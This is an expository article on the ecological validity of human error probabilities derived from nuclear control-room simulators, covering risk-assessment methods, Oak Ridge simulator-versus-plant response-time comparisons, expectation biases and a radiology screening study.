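# Ecological validity of simulator-derived human error rates

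## What a simulator error rate measures and what validity means

Nuclear power plants rely on a small control-room crew to recognise an accident and bring the reactor to a safe state. Risk analysts estimate how often such crews fail, and much of their evidence comes from simulators, where crews work through accidents that almost never happen at a real plant. The ecological validity of a simulator-derived error rate is how closely it matches the rate at which the same crews would fail in a real plant. AI developers face a similar question when they test a model in a constructed environment and want to know how it will behave on real tasks for real users.

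### Human failures in a risk model

A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a model that calculates the probability of an accident from the failure probabilities of equipment and people. Analysts start from an initiating event, such as a broken pipe or a loss of outside power, and trace which further failures it would take to damage the reactor core. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines a minimal cutset as the smallest such combination. For instance, if a plant loses outside power and all its emergency diesel generators fail, the electric cooling pumps stop even if nothing is wrong with them, so those two failures make up a minimal cutset.

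Some of the failures in a cutset are human. Human reliability analysis (HRA) is the part of a PRA that identifies these failures and estimates their probabilities. The PRA represents each one as a human failure event, which the NRC defines as the loss of a component, system or function through human inaction or inappropriate action. Its probability is the human error probability (HEP), the chance that a person or crew fails a defined task under defined conditions. Suppose, with invented figures, that an accident begins once in 1,000 years of reactor operation and that the crew fails to stop it one time in 100. That sequence then occurs once in 100,000 years. If the true HEP is three in 100, the true frequency is three times as high, and better data on pumps and valves would not correct the estimate.

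Regulators use these results when they judge a plant's request to change its licence or decide how serious an incident was. However, the NRC's *Good Practices for Implementing Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (2005) describes a "lack of consistency among practitioners" in HRA. In *Bridging the Simulator Gap*, Rachel Shirley and Carol Smidts of Ohio State University call HRA the "weak link" in PRA, even after fifty years of research and development.

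A human failure event needs a tight definition before anyone can put a number on it. The NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (2022), a current HRA method, asks the analyst to state what counts as success, which cue starts the task, when the task ends, how much time the crew has and how much it needs. The time available runs from the moment the crew acknowledges the cue to the moment when acting no longer helps. The time required is the time to detect, understand and decide, plus the time to carry out the action. The method then splits the HEP into two parts:

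P = 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt)

Here Pc is the probability that the crew gets the task wrong despite having enough time, and Pt is the probability that the time required exceeds the time available. A typical human failure event is therefore defined as "the crew does not do X within t minutes". A crew that takes every correct step but finishes a minute late has failed, and changing t can change the error rate calculated from the same simulator runs.

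### Why analysts turn to simulators

Real emergencies are too rare to supply these numbers, and the existing records are incomplete. Calculating an error rate requires a count of failures and a count of opportunities. Boring, Whaley and colleagues (2007), in *Capturing Control Room Simulator Data With the HERA Database*, explain that event reports document the human actions with a known causal link to the outcome and usually omit the rest, including actions that helped. Plants do not report routine safe operation at all. Most successes therefore go unrecorded, and the number of opportunities is unknown. An inspection team can reconstruct everything the operators did, but that is expensive and seldom worthwhile for a minor event.

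Expert judgment is the usual substitute for observed data. In *On the Use of Simulators to Gather Human Performance Data*, de Abreu, Maturana and Martins (2023) say that most HRA methods rely on it, and warn that experts bring their own biases and reason poorly about probabilities. In a simulator, investigators can observe crews directly. They can give successive crews the same accident, change one condition at a time, record successes as well as failures, and measure response times to the second.

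Simulators differ a good deal in what they reproduce. De Abreu and colleagues take over a classification from the International Atomic Energy Agency:

- A full-scope simulator joins a detailed computer model of the plant to a replica of its control room.
- A part-task simulator covers one piece of the work, such as starting a diesel generator, sometimes more accurately than a full-scope machine.
- A basic-principle simulator illustrates the physics of the plant, often on an ordinary desktop computer.
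- A compact simulator keeps the detailed plant model but replaces the control panels with screens.

A simulator's purpose matters as well as its hardware. *The use of simulators in human factors studies within the nuclear industry* (2011) contrasts training simulators with research simulators. Far more crews use training simulators, since operators practise in them throughout their careers. But as Boring and colleagues point out, the log files of a training run alone don't show which conditions the instructor varied or what influenced the crew. In a research simulator, such as the one at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, investigators can build in those measurements from the start. Bye, Lois and colleagues used Halden in *International HRA Empirical Study* (2011) to test how well HRA methods predict the performance of real plant crews on nine actions in steam generator tube ruptures.

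### A tube rupture in the simulator

Trainers and researchers often simulate a steam generator tube rupture. In a pressurised-water reactor, hot coolant from the core runs through thin tubes inside the steam generators and boils the water around them, making steam that drives the turbine. If a tube breaks, radioactive coolant leaks into the steam side. The steam side has relief valves outside the containment building, so a rupture combined with core damage gives radioactive material a way around the containment, according to the NRC glossary. The crew has to work out which generator is leaking and isolate it.

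The NRC's *Dynamic Simulator Examination*, an instructors' guide for one operator licensing examination, shows how such a session runs. An examination is more formal than ordinary training but follows much the same sequence. The instructors set the simulator to full power, with one emergency diesel generator and one auxiliary feedwater pump out of service. The crew takes over through a shift turnover and runs the plant under normal conditions for five minutes.

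Then the instructors start a small leak in one steam generator, which grows from about 40 gallons a day to 70 over ten minutes. The crew checks a radiation monitor, asks for chemistry samples and opens the procedure for a leaking tube. The crew learns about much of the plant outside the control room only from the instructor, who answers as the field operator sent to read a gauge. The instructor also answers as the shift manager, whose post nobody fills in this exercise. Under the guide, nobody may report leakage above 75 gallons a day, which keeps the crew on a slow, orderly shutdown.

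Once the crew has lowered reactor power by more than five per cent, the instructors add a failed control-rod indicator, and then a pressure channel that reads falsely high. When the crew has dealt with both, the tube ruptures. The leak grows roughly ten thousandfold, to 500 gallons a minute. The crew shuts the reactor down, starts the pumps that inject emergency cooling water, and works through the general emergency procedure, E-0. It checks the turbine, the power supplies, the valves and the pumps in order, and has to start an auxiliary feedwater pump by hand because the automatic start has failed. E-0 doesn't call for a check of the steam generator tubes until step 32. The crew then identifies the rupture from high radiation readings and a water level that keeps rising, and moves to a second procedure, E-3.

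Following procedure E-3, the crew confirms which steam generator has ruptured, closes its steam valve and stops feeding it water. Rochester Gas and Electric's *Steam Generator Tube Rupture* (2003), the Ginna plant's version of E-3, is 42 pages long. In the examination, the instructor adds a second leak, from the reactor's coolant pipes, as soon as the steam valve closes. The run takes 90 minutes, about two thirds of it in emergency procedures. The examiners record who takes each expected action and when. They treat three actions as critical, including isolating the ruptured generator before the crew moves on to the next procedure.

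After a training run, the instructor and crew discuss what happened, and data-collection schemes such as SACADA and HuREX draw on these sessions. Researchers collect more data. Boring and colleagues list the measures in use at Halden: an open interview with the crew, the operators' own ratings of the conditions that helped or hindered them, an expert observer's ratings and commentary, audio and video recordings, and a time-stamped log of every interaction with the controls.

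### From runs to a rate

The arithmetic is simple. For a given task,

HEP = number of failures ÷ number of opportunities

Boring and colleagues describe a hypothetical study in which ten crews face a tube rupture, divided into six tasks from detecting the rupture to balancing the pressures. One crew does not lower the reactor coolant pressure in time. Another at first fails to stop the emergency injection, then does so well after the other crews. Several different error rates correctly describe these ten runs. The HEP for lowering the pressure is 0.1. The HEP for stopping the injection is also 0.1 if the analyst counts the initial lapse, but zero under the usual PRA convention of counting only errors the crew never corrects. Pooling all six tasks gives at most two failures in 60 opportunities, a rate of at most about 0.03.

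Small samples also make error rates uncertain. If crews failed one time in four, there would still be about a six per cent chance of seeing no failures in ten runs, so ten runs without a failure are weak evidence about whether the HEP is 0.1 or 0.001. De Abreu and colleagues note that opportunities are scarce for high-level tasks, such as managing a whole accident, and plentiful for small ones, such as reading an indicator. Analysts can get more data by counting at the lower level, but they must then estimate the probability of the large failure from the small ones.

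More runs will shrink this sampling error, but not the error that comes from differences between the simulator and the plant. Ten thousand runs would give an excellent estimate of how often crews fail in the simulator, but the PRA requires an estimate of how often they fail in the plant.

### What validity means

Ecological validity here means the degree to which performance in the test setting matches performance in the real one. The psychologist Egon Brunswik, who introduced the term, used it more narrowly for the relation between a cue that reaches the senses and the thing in the world that the cue indicates. In a 1952 passage that the Brunswik Society (2022) reproduces, he calls it "a statistical concept based on the principles of contingency or correlation". In his sense, a radiation alarm has high ecological validity if it usually sounds when a tube has ruptured and seldom otherwise,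 whether the alarm is in a simulator or a power station.

Brunswik used a separate term, "representative design", for sampling experimental conditions from the environment to which the researcher wants to generalise. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes this from ecological validity, but many researchers merged the two, and "ecological validity" came to mean an experiment's general resemblance to real life. *The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience*, a commentary on a 2019 article, still objects to this and tries to restore the original definitions. The broader usage has nevertheless prevailed, and it is the one that fits simulators. It can mislead, though, because people may behave unusually even in a control room that looks exactly right, so a realistic setting is at best a reason to expect realistic performance.

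Researchers on driving simulators distinguish absolute from relative validity. A simulator has absolute validity for a measure if it gives the same values as the real task, and relative validity if the values differ but their order, or the direction of an effect, is the same. Blaauw (1982), in *Driving Experience and Task Demands in Simulator and Instrumented Car*, compared drivers in a fixed simulator with drivers in an instrumented car on a straight road. The simulator had good absolute validity for speed control but only relative validity for control of position across the lane. Blaauw attributed this shortfall to the missing sensation of sideways movement.

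Such a result does not automatically apply to other simulators. Knapper, Christoph and colleagues, in *Comparing a driving simulator to the real road regarding distracted driving speed*, had 16 people drive one route twice in a simulator and twice on the real road, and could not establish absolute validity even for speed. Validity seems to be a property of a particular measure in a particular simulator, not of simulators in general.

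In HRA, relative validity is enough for finding out which step of a procedure gives crews the most trouble, or whether a misleading gauge makes their performance worse. A PRA needs absolute validity, or a trustworthy correction, because it multiplies HEPs into accident frequencies. Even relative validity is not guaranteed. Suppose crews in the plant miss an alarm five times in 100 and mishandle a valve three times in 100. If crews are more alert in the simulator and miss the alarm only once in 100 times, but mishandle the valve as often as they do in the plant, the simulator will rank the two tasks in the wrong order.

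### The list of biases

Shirley and Smidts listed the ways a simulator can distort performance, based on the literature on flight, driving and anaesthesia simulators. They distinguish environmental biases, caused by physical differences between the simulator and the control room, from motivational biases, caused by operators knowing that the setting is artificial. The last column of the table gives the expected effect on the measured error rate, which for several entries is inferred from the definition, not measured.

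| Bias | What happens | Expected effect on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| **Environmental** | | |
| Context effects | The simulator differs from the control room, for example in how fast the plant responds | Either way |
| Technology bias | Operators handle a digital copy of analogue controls better or worse than the originals | Either way |
| Simulator sickness | Operators suffer headaches, nausea or fatigue from the equipment | Higher |
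| **Motivational** | | |
| Hypervigilance | Operators are extra alert because someone is watching or because they expect trouble | Lower |
| Cavalier behaviour | Operators are lax because nothing real is at stake | Higher |
| Incentive effects | A reward or a grade pushes performance up artificially | Lower |
| Prominent hypothesis bias | Operators expect one particular accident and read the indications in its light | Lower if they guess right, higher if they guess wrong |
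| Policy response bias | Operators act as the rules or the observer would want, and not as they normally work | Fewer skipped steps, perhaps slower work |

Environmental biases shrink as the simulator becomes more like the real control room, and technology bias disappears in a full-scope simulator with the plant's own type of controls. Better hardware reduces motivational biases much less, because even in a perfect replica the crew knows it is in a simulator.

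The entries can also have opposite effects, and sometimes the remedy for one produces another. A grade or a payment can correct carelessness, but Shirley and Smidts warn that too strong an incentive brings hypervigilance back. Simulator crews may do better than plant crews because they are waiting for something to break, as is commonly assumed, but the list does not establish this. A crew can be alert to the first alarm and careless about what happens afterwards, and the two effects may partly cancel or may fall on different tasks. Determining whether simulator error rates are too low or too high, and by how much, requires records of what crews did in real accidents.

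## Simulator crews compared with crews in real plant events

Between 1980 and 1985, Oak Ridge National Laboratory compared simulator crews with plant crews for the NRC. Investigators timed how long crews in training simulators took to make their first correct response, and compared this with times from plant records of the same kinds of events. Experienced crews from boiling-water reactors responded six to seven times faster in the simulator than crews did in real plants. Less experienced crews from pressurised-water reactors were no faster in the simulator, and may have been slower. These results do not provide the consistent relationship that the investigators had hoped to use to convert simulator times into plant times.

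### Why a design standard needed response times

The programme grew out of the problem of deciding which plant safety actions to automate and which to leave to the operators. Many designers used the "ten-minute rule", a rule of thumb under which no safety function may depend on an operator during the first ten minutes of an accident. In the programme's pilot study, *Safety Related Operator Action*, Bott and Haas found no written basis for the rule and noted that designers often used other intervals.

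In 1973 a writing group of the American Nuclear Society began work on a standard to replace it, under the draft name ANSI N660. A designer using the draft works backwards from the time when the plant would exceed a safety limit. Suppose, with invented figures, that this would happen 26 minutes after the first alarm. The pump that prevents it needs three minutes to take effect, and starting it requires two switch operations, for each of which the draft allows at least 45 seconds. The operators must therefore begin within 21.5 minutes of the alarm. If the draft requires a 20-minute margin for this class of accident, the designer may rely on the operators. If it requires 30 minutes, the designer must automate the pump or change the system to gain time.

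The margins grew with the severity and rarity of the accident. According to Krois and Haas (1985), in *Collection and Analysis of Training Simulator Data*, the reasoning was that a rare, severe event would shock the operators, who would need extra time to recover before they acted. The writing group had no good data on how much extra time. In 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, favoured much longer margins, for example an hour. The version the group released for trial in 1976 started at ten minutes for the mildest class of event. According to Bott and Haas, the group later proposed to keep the structure of the standard and fill in the values only when research gave some basis for them.

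Serious accidents were too rare to supply enough data, so Bott and Haas suggested using real events to calibrate the simulator. If plant crews consistently took twice as long as simulator crews on the same events, for example, analysts could double any simulator time, including times for accidents that had never happened. Beare, Crowe and colleagues (1982), in *Criteria for Safety-Related Nuclear Power Plant Operator Actions*, state that this requires a reasonably consistent relationship between simulator and plant. If plant crews took twice as long on a broken pipe and ten times as long on a failed valve, analysts would not know which factor to apply to a fire.

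### Timing crews in the simulator and in the plant

The contractor General Physics Corporation ran the simulator exercises. Krois and Haas count 34 pressurised-water reactor crews, who faced 21 different event sequences in total, and 24 boiling-water reactor crews, who faced ten. (A boiling-water reactor makes steam in the reactor itself, without steam generators.) The boiling-water crews came from three utilities, whereas Oak Ridge National Laboratory drew 24 of the pressurised-water crews from one utility.

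The exercises ran alongside the operators' regular training, and the crews did not know which events to expect. Investigators told them to respond as they would in an operating plant and asked them not to discuss the events with other operators. A program on the simulator's computer, the Performance Measurement System, recorded every switch movement and every change in an alarm, lamp or meter.

The measured time ran from the first sign of trouble in the control room to the first correct action by any crew member. The investigators had taken the list of correct actions from the plant's procedures. Krois and Haas say that such an action showed that the crew had made at least an initial assessment of the situation.

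Field times took much more work to collect. *Safety-Related Operator Actions* (Kozinsky, Gray and colleagues, 1984) reports that Memphis State University's Center for Nuclear Studies collected them in 1980 and 1981. Investigators first searched Licensee Event Reports, which plants file with the NRC after certain kinds of events, for real events that corresponded to the simulator exercises. They visited the plants to examine detailed records, then reconstructed each event, identified the operators' actions and tabulated the times.

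Real plant events yielded little data. Event reports had misleading titles, many records lacked the times of alarms and actions, and plants differed in what they kept and how accurately. Access was also a problem. Bott and Haas had found some utility managers reluctant to spend staff time on site visits, and noted that public criticism of nuclear power did not encourage utilities to discuss past accidents.

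### What the times showed

Krois and Haas report that experienced boiling-water crews' response times were six to seven times shorter, and less variable, in the simulator than in the field data. For relatively inexperienced pressurised-water crews, simulator times "may be as great or greater than" typical field times. Krois and Haas call the findings suggestive but certainly not conclusive. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Criteria for safety-related nuclear power plant operator actions* (1983), which reports the comparison in full, also presents it as preliminary.

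The programme's other results give little support to the idea that the contrast arises because veterans know simulator exercises well enough to react at once and newer operators do not. In the boiling-water exercises, Beare and colleagues found only a weak correlation between a crew's collective experience and faster responses. Krois and Haas say that, across the whole programme, experience had no consistent effect on response times or error rates. Two later experiments, with 16 boiling-water crews and 20 pressurised-water crews, compared crews under more and less experienced supervisors and found no significant difference in overall performance. In the boiling-water experiment, the crews with less experienced supervisors tended to finish their tasks sooner.

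Reactor type, simulator, events and utilities also differed between the two groups, and any of these could have produced the contrast. A later result suggests that the choice of plants mattered. The first pressurised-water comparison included field data from other plants, and simulator and field times came closer together when investigators collected field data from the plant that the simulator copied. Plants of the same type can have different alarms, procedures and control panels, so part of the apparent simulator effect may be a difference between plants. The same could be true of the boiling-water result, where data from the crews' own plants might have narrowed or widened the gap. By 1985 a second field study was under way, using data only from the plant that the simulator copied.

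Beare and colleagues found that crews in the programme's simulator exercises generally responded within the intervals that the draft standard allowed, though their response times did not vary with the severity of the event as the draft assumed. The finding that crews responded in time is much less reassuring if crews at real boiling-water plants take six or seven times as long.

### Sudden and gradual events

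An average can also hide differences between kinds of event. Beare, Dorris and Kozinsky (1982), in *Response times of nuclear power plant operations*, separated sudden "step" events from slowly developing "ramp" events. In the licensing examination described earlier, the slowly growing leak is a ramp event and the rupture that follows is a step event.

In real plants, crews typically took much longer to respond to gradual events than to sudden ones, and their response times to gradual events varied much more. Simulator crews' response times varied about as much for both kinds of event. They also responded to gradual events about as quickly as to sudden ones, perhaps because they were already watching for something to go wrong.

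This is a failure of relative validity, which is more serious than simulator crews being uniformly too fast. An analyst who used simulator times to decide whether gradual or sudden events leave crews less time to spare would miss a large difference in the plant. A single correction factor would not fix the times either. In a hypothetical example, plant crews have a median response time of one minute for sudden events and eight minutes for gradual ones, while simulator crews take one minute for both. The best single factor would be about 2.8, which would make the corrected times nearly three times too long for sudden events and nearly three times too short for gradual ones.

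However, a crew with an hour to respond to a gradual event may reasonably spend ten minutes checking whether an instrument has failed before it acts. The measure counts those ten minutes the same as ten minutes in which nobody noticed the drift. Part of the field delay could therefore be sensible caution, which simulator crews had less reason to exercise because they could assume the fault was real.

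### How far the comparison can be trusted

Krois and Haas name the imprecision of plant logs and the shortage of usable events as the two main problems with the field data. Operators who kept a log by hand usually rounded to the nearest minute, and often wrote the entry from memory some time afterwards. Rounding alone probably does not explain the boiling-water result. If a crew acts 30 seconds after an alarm, the rounded log will show either no delay or a delay of one minute, with equal probability. This leaves the average correct but exaggerates the spread. Rounding could thus account for some of the extra variability among fast responses in the field, but it does not easily explain typical times six times as long. It would distort the results more if investigators had to discard events with no recorded delay, because a crew that acted within ten seconds could then enter the data only as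 a one-minute response.

Selection bias may matter more, because a plant files an event report when something crosses a reporting threshold, and a quick, correct action can prevent that. In the simulator, every run counts, including those in which the crew caught the problem at once. The field sample may therefore contain too many slow responses, which would make the gap between simulator and plant look larger than it is.

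Beare and colleagues also point out that the simulator exercises did not reproduce the variety of conditions under which real events occur, and they suspect that this variety explains the extreme spread of the field times. A real fault may appear during maintenance, a test or a change of shift, or while other alarms need attention. The comparison therefore mixes two effects. Operators may behave differently because they know they are in a simulator, and the simulated events may be easier to notice and respond to. Better exercises could remove the second effect, which Brunswik would have called a lack of representative design, but not the first.

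Kozinsky and colleagues describe the programme's attempt at a closer match, in which investigators chose an actual event at a boiling-water plant, documented it task by task, and replayed it in that plant's own simulator with an experienced crew. This removes differences between plants and makes the circumstances much more alike, but one replay cannot establish an error rate. They also built a computer model of operator performance, partly from the simulator data, and its predictions generally agreed with field times for a failed relief valve. This is slight evidence that simulator data can predict plant times for a well-understood event, though Kozinsky and colleagues say the model needs more extensive demonstrations.

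#### The first correct action

The choice of measure is a more basic limitation, because the first correct action can come before the crew understands what has happened. Beare and colleagues explain in their account of the boiling-water exercises that operators have to memorise immediate actions for particular alarms, and often take them before opening the written procedure. They may also act on symptoms without a full diagnosis, and use the plant's reaction to help them find the cause.

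A tube rupture shows why this matters for risk assessment. A crew may correctly shut down the reactor or start a pump within moments, but the human failure event in the risk model is likely to be something like "the crew does not isolate the ruptured generator within t minutes". In the examination described earlier, the general emergency procedure does not reach the check for a ruptured tube until step 32. A crew that is six times faster to its first action will not necessarily be six times faster through the 31 steps before that check, because much of that time is spent reading, checking and talking.

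#### Times without failures

Even a perfect comparison of response times would address only the part of an HEP that comes from running out of time (Pt), not the part that comes from errors made with time to spare (Pc).

The Oak Ridge investigators counted one kind of error in the simulator: omissions, meaning actions that the procedures called for but the crew did not take. Krois and Haas put the overall omission rate at about five per cent. The field comparison covered only response times, so there is no matching figure from real events. Error rates and response times had no apparent relationship in the simulator, so the exercises do not support inferring that plant crews make more errors because they are slower.

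After comparing the simulator and field data, Kozinsky and colleagues concluded that time alone was an unsatisfactory measure of whether designers could safely assign a task to operators. Operators can fail even when they have enough time, though having too little may guarantee failure.

Meanwhile the NRC had to work with assumed failure rates. *Item B-17*, its record of the operator-action issue, includes a March 1982 cost-benefit analysis which assumes that trained operators fail about once in 100 demands in the stressful early period of an accident and once in 1,000 later. According to the analysis, the uncertainties were very large, and a more rigorous analysis could change the value-to-cost score by a factor of 10 to 100 in either direction. The draft standard became ANS-58.8 in 1984, with time margins that *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions* describes as conservative.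 The NRC resolved the operator-action issue in 2000 without new requirements. Its staff judged that better training, plant-specific simulators, new emergency procedures and a programme of plant-by-plant risk examinations had dealt with the concern.

### Real tube ruptures

Steam generator tube ruptures are among the few serious accidents that real crews have faced a fair number of times. MacDonald, Shah and colleagues (1996) review ten in *Steam Generator Tube Failures*. Eight happened in the United States, at Point Beach, Surry, Prairie Island, Ginna, Fort Calhoun, North Anna, McGuire and Palo Verde. The other two happened at Doel in Belgium and Mihama in Japan. Ruptures occurred about once every two years over two decades, and the crews did not always find the plant easy to control.

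A steam generator tube rupture leaves a much fuller record than an ordinary equipment fault. Starostecki's *Preliminary Review of the Steam Generator Tube Rupture Event* describes how the NRC's regional office studied the rupture at Ginna on 25 January 1982. Reviewers did their own analysis, interviewed operators and managers, and examined the instrument responses and equipment failures. With such evidence, an investigator can try to time both the crew's first action and the steps that matter for a risk model, such as isolating the steam generator.

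Ten cases can still reveal only large differences. If the times to isolate the generator follow the same sort of distribution as the Oak Ridge response times, in which the 95th percentile averaged five times the median, an estimate of the typical time from ten ruptures would have a 95 per cent confidence interval running from about half the estimate to nearly double it. That would be enough to detect a sixfold gap between simulator and plant, but not a gap of 50 per cent, which could matter a good deal to a crew with a tight deadline.

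Changes in procedures make the comparison harder. Kozinsky and colleagues note that in the early 1980s the industry was replacing event-based procedures, in which the crew identifies the accident and then follows the instructions for it, with symptom-based ones, in which the crew responds to key readings before it knows the cause. Some of the ten ruptures happened before that change and some after. A modern simulator crew that isolates a generator faster than a crew did in the 1970s may be faster because its instructions are better. The same problem affects a direct comparison of the ten real crews with the Halden simulator crews in Lois, Dang and colleagues' *International HRA Empirical Study – Phase 1 Report*.

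The replay method would be a fairer test. Investigators could reproduce each rupture in the simulator of the plant where it happened, using several crews and the procedures used at the time, and see where the real crew's time falls among the simulator times. If being in a simulator made no difference, each real crew would have an even chance of being slower than the simulator median, and the chance of all ten being slower would be about 1 in 1,000. Ten events could therefore be enough to detect a consistent bias, though not to measure its size very precisely.

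### From faster responses to error probabilities

A difference in response times can produce a far larger difference in the probability of being late. According to Krois and Haas, the response times fitted a lognormal distribution, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. Most responses are fairly quick and a few take very long. If the median time is m and the crew has time T available, then

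P(late) = 1 − Φ(ln(T/m)/s)

Here Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard bell curve below z, and s measures the spread. Beare and colleagues report that the 95th percentile is on average five times the median, which gives s = ln 5 ÷ 1.645, or about 0.98.

The following example uses this spread and a simulator speed-up of 6.5 from the Oak Ridge results; the other figures are invented. Suppose a crew has ten minutes to act and the median response time in the plant is three minutes. Then ln(10/3) is 1.20, dividing by the spread of 0.98 gives 1.23, and the probability of being late is about 0.11. In the simulator, the median is 6.5 times shorter, or about 28 seconds. The same calculation gives 3.14 and a probability of about 0.0008, which is about 130 times lower than in the plant.

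The simulator times also varied less, so their s should be smaller. The last column of the table uses s = 0.67, which puts the 95th percentile at three times the median.

| Time available | Plant: median 3 min, s = 0.98 | Simulator: median 28 s, s = 0.98 | Simulator: median 28 s, s = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| 10 minutes | 0.11 | 0.0008 | 0.000002 |
| 30 minutes | 0.009 | 0.00001 | 0.0000000002 |

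With the same spread in both settings, the simulator understates the probability of a late response by a factor of about 18 when the crew has three minutes, and about 900 when it has 30. An analyst therefore cannot fix the problem by multiplying every simulator-derived HEP by one number, even if the ratio between plant and simulator times is constant. The reduced spread makes the discrepancy much worse at all three deadlines. (If the time available were shorter than the median, a smaller spread would have the opposite effect and make lateness more likely.)

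The smallest numbers in the table are not credible as error rates. Oak Ridge timed 58 crews in these exercises, too few to show whether the curve still holds at two in a million, let alone two in ten billion. Other kinds of failure dominate well before the probability falls that low. Suppose a crew also has a one per cent chance of getting the task wrong even with enough time, in both the simulator and the plant. With ten minutes available, the total HEP is then about 0.12 in the plant and 0.011 in the simulator. This narrows the gap from a factor of 130 to a factor of 11, which is still large enough to change the conclusions of a risk assessment.

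All of this assumes that the boiling-water result applies. If the pressurised-water result is the better guide, plant and simulator medians are similar, and the simulator gives roughly the right probability or one that is too high. The Oak Ridge data are therefore compatible both with a simulator figure for the same task that is about right and with one that is 130 times too low.

Dolby (1990), in *A Comparison of Operator Response Times Predicted by the HCR Model*, timed operators on a full-scope nuclear simulator and compared the results with the human cognitive reliability (HCR) model. The model estimates the probability that a crew has not yet responded after a given time. Analysts must supply the median response time and the type of behaviour involved, which can be an automatic skill, following a rule, or reasoning from knowledge of the plant. The measured times agreed with the model's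 basic framework, but the results were very sensitive to the type of behaviour the analyst chose. The timings and the operators' own judgments of how they behaved differently in the plant also led Dolby to question the recommended ways of estimating the median, particularly when analysts apply simulator measurements to a real plant.

Dolby's study thus supports the general shape of such a curve more than the median that sets its position. An error in the median can greatly change the estimated probability of failure. In the example above, if the true plant median is six minutes rather than three, the probability of missing the ten-minute deadline rises from 0.11 to 0.30.

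## Crews in a simulator expect something to go wrong

Operators can be fairly sure that something will break during a simulator session, but at the plant they may work for years without an emergency. Krois and Haas thought it reasonable that crews in training would expect emergencies and so detect the symptoms sooner, even though nobody had told them which events were coming. Shirley and Smidts class this as hypervigilance and treat the expectation of one particular accident as a separate bias.

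### What expectation changes

People who expect trouble watch their instruments more closely. Shirley and Smidts cite a 2002 study of anaesthesia simulators by Hotchkiss, Biddle and Fallacaro, in which the anaesthesia provider anticipated that something would go wrong in at least 64 per cent of the scenarios. Providers showed "overattention" to the monitors in nearly 70 per cent. The recording camera was a significant distraction in 26 per cent, so being studied can also draw attention away from the patient. These figures do not show how much better the providers performed than they would have in a real operating theatre.

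People who expect a problem also need less evidence before they treat a sign of one as real. According to Aviation Week's *Handling Surprises In The Real World, Part 2*, pilots on a simulated take-off quickly interpret the slightest abnormality as an engine failure.

A person who expects an event can also plan a response. *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) describes surprise as a mismatch between new information and the mental "frame" a person uses to understand the situation. A surprised pilot has to find a new frame before the right procedure comes to mind, which takes effort and can go wrong. A pilot who expects the event can find that frame beforehand.

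Asking people to behave normally does not stop them from expecting something to go wrong. Kauppi, Andersson Hagiwara and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring realism in high-fidelity ambulance simulation*, staged an emergency call for 16 ambulance clinicians, with actors as the patient and a bystander. The clinicians knew nothing about the case in advance and had been told to follow their usual routines. The clinicians found the scenario realistic, but some had anticipated a "twist" and adjusted their approach.

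### How rare faults raise the threshold

Signal detection theory gives a way to calculate how expectation affects missed faults. Suppose an operator must decide whether an ambiguous reading indicates a fault. Without a fault, the evidence varies from one occasion to the next along a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A fault moves the whole curve up by d′, the operator's sensitivity. The operator reports a fault whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold, so raising the threshold produces fewer false alarms and more misses.

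The best threshold depends on how common faults are. The operator should report a fault when the evidence is at least β times as likely with a fault as without one. If a miss and a false alarm cost the same, then

ln(β) = ln(P(no fault) / P(fault))

and the threshold lies at d′/2 + ln(β)/d′ on the evidence scale.

An operator with a sensitivity of d′ = 3 misses about 7 per cent of faults when half the trials contain one, because ln(β) is then zero and the threshold is 1.5. If only one per cent of trials contain a fault, ln(β) is ln(99), or about 4.6, and the threshold rises to 3.03. This is slightly above the average evidence that a fault produces, so the operator misses about 51 per cent of faults. False alarms fall from about 7 per cent of fault-free trials to about 0.1 per cent. The operator is equally skilled and careful in both cases. When faults are this rare, a lower threshold would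 add more false alarms than it would prevent misses.

People in laboratory experiments also miss more targets when targets are rarer. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which participants searched displays for a target. They missed 7 per cent of targets when half the displays contained one, 16 per cent when a tenth did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did. The ideal operator with d′ = 3 would miss 7, 22 and 51 per cent at those three frequencies.

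A control room differs from this example in two ways that reduce misses. A loud alarm is much clearer than an ambiguous reading, so d′ is higher. A missed fault can also do far more harm than an unnecessary check. To allow for this, the operator multiplies β by the harm from a false alarm divided by the harm from a miss, which lowers the threshold. The table shows the percentage of faults that an ideal operator would miss.

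| Clarity of the signal and cost of a miss | Fault in 50% of trials | Fault in 1% of trials |
|---|---|---|
| d′ = 3, miss costs the same as a false alarm | 7% | 51% |
| d′ = 3, miss costs 20 times as much | 0.6% | 17% |
| d′ = 6, miss costs the same as a false alarm | 0.13% | 1.3% |
| d′ = 6, miss costs 20 times as much | 0.02% | 0.3% |

The gap between the columns shrinks from 44 percentage points to less than one. The ratio does not shrink, but it matters less once other kinds of failure are included, as in the earlier example of response times. If a crew that notices the alarm still has a one per cent chance of responding wrongly, the total probability of failure in the third row is about 1.1 per cent when faults are common and 2.3 per cent when they are rare. These totals differ by a factor of two, while the misses alone differ by a factor of nine.

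### The same cancers at work and in a test

Breast-cancer screening allows a direct test of whether experts miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal workload of 14 hospital radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of cancers in the workload from about 0.3 per cent to about one per cent, and no radiologist reported recognising an added case. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory in about three hours, knowing they were in a study.

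The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers at work and 12 per cent of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed. False alarms rose from 20 per cent of the healthy cases at work to 27 per cent in the laboratory, though this difference was not statistically significant.

Experienced radiologists did better on identical cases in the test than in their ordinary work, but Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings differed in more than the frequency of cancer. They doubt that motivation explains the result, since radiologists should try harder for what they take to be real patients. These differences make it harder to isolate the effect of rarity, but they also make the study a good analogy for training simulators, which differ from the plant both in how often faults occur and in being a test.

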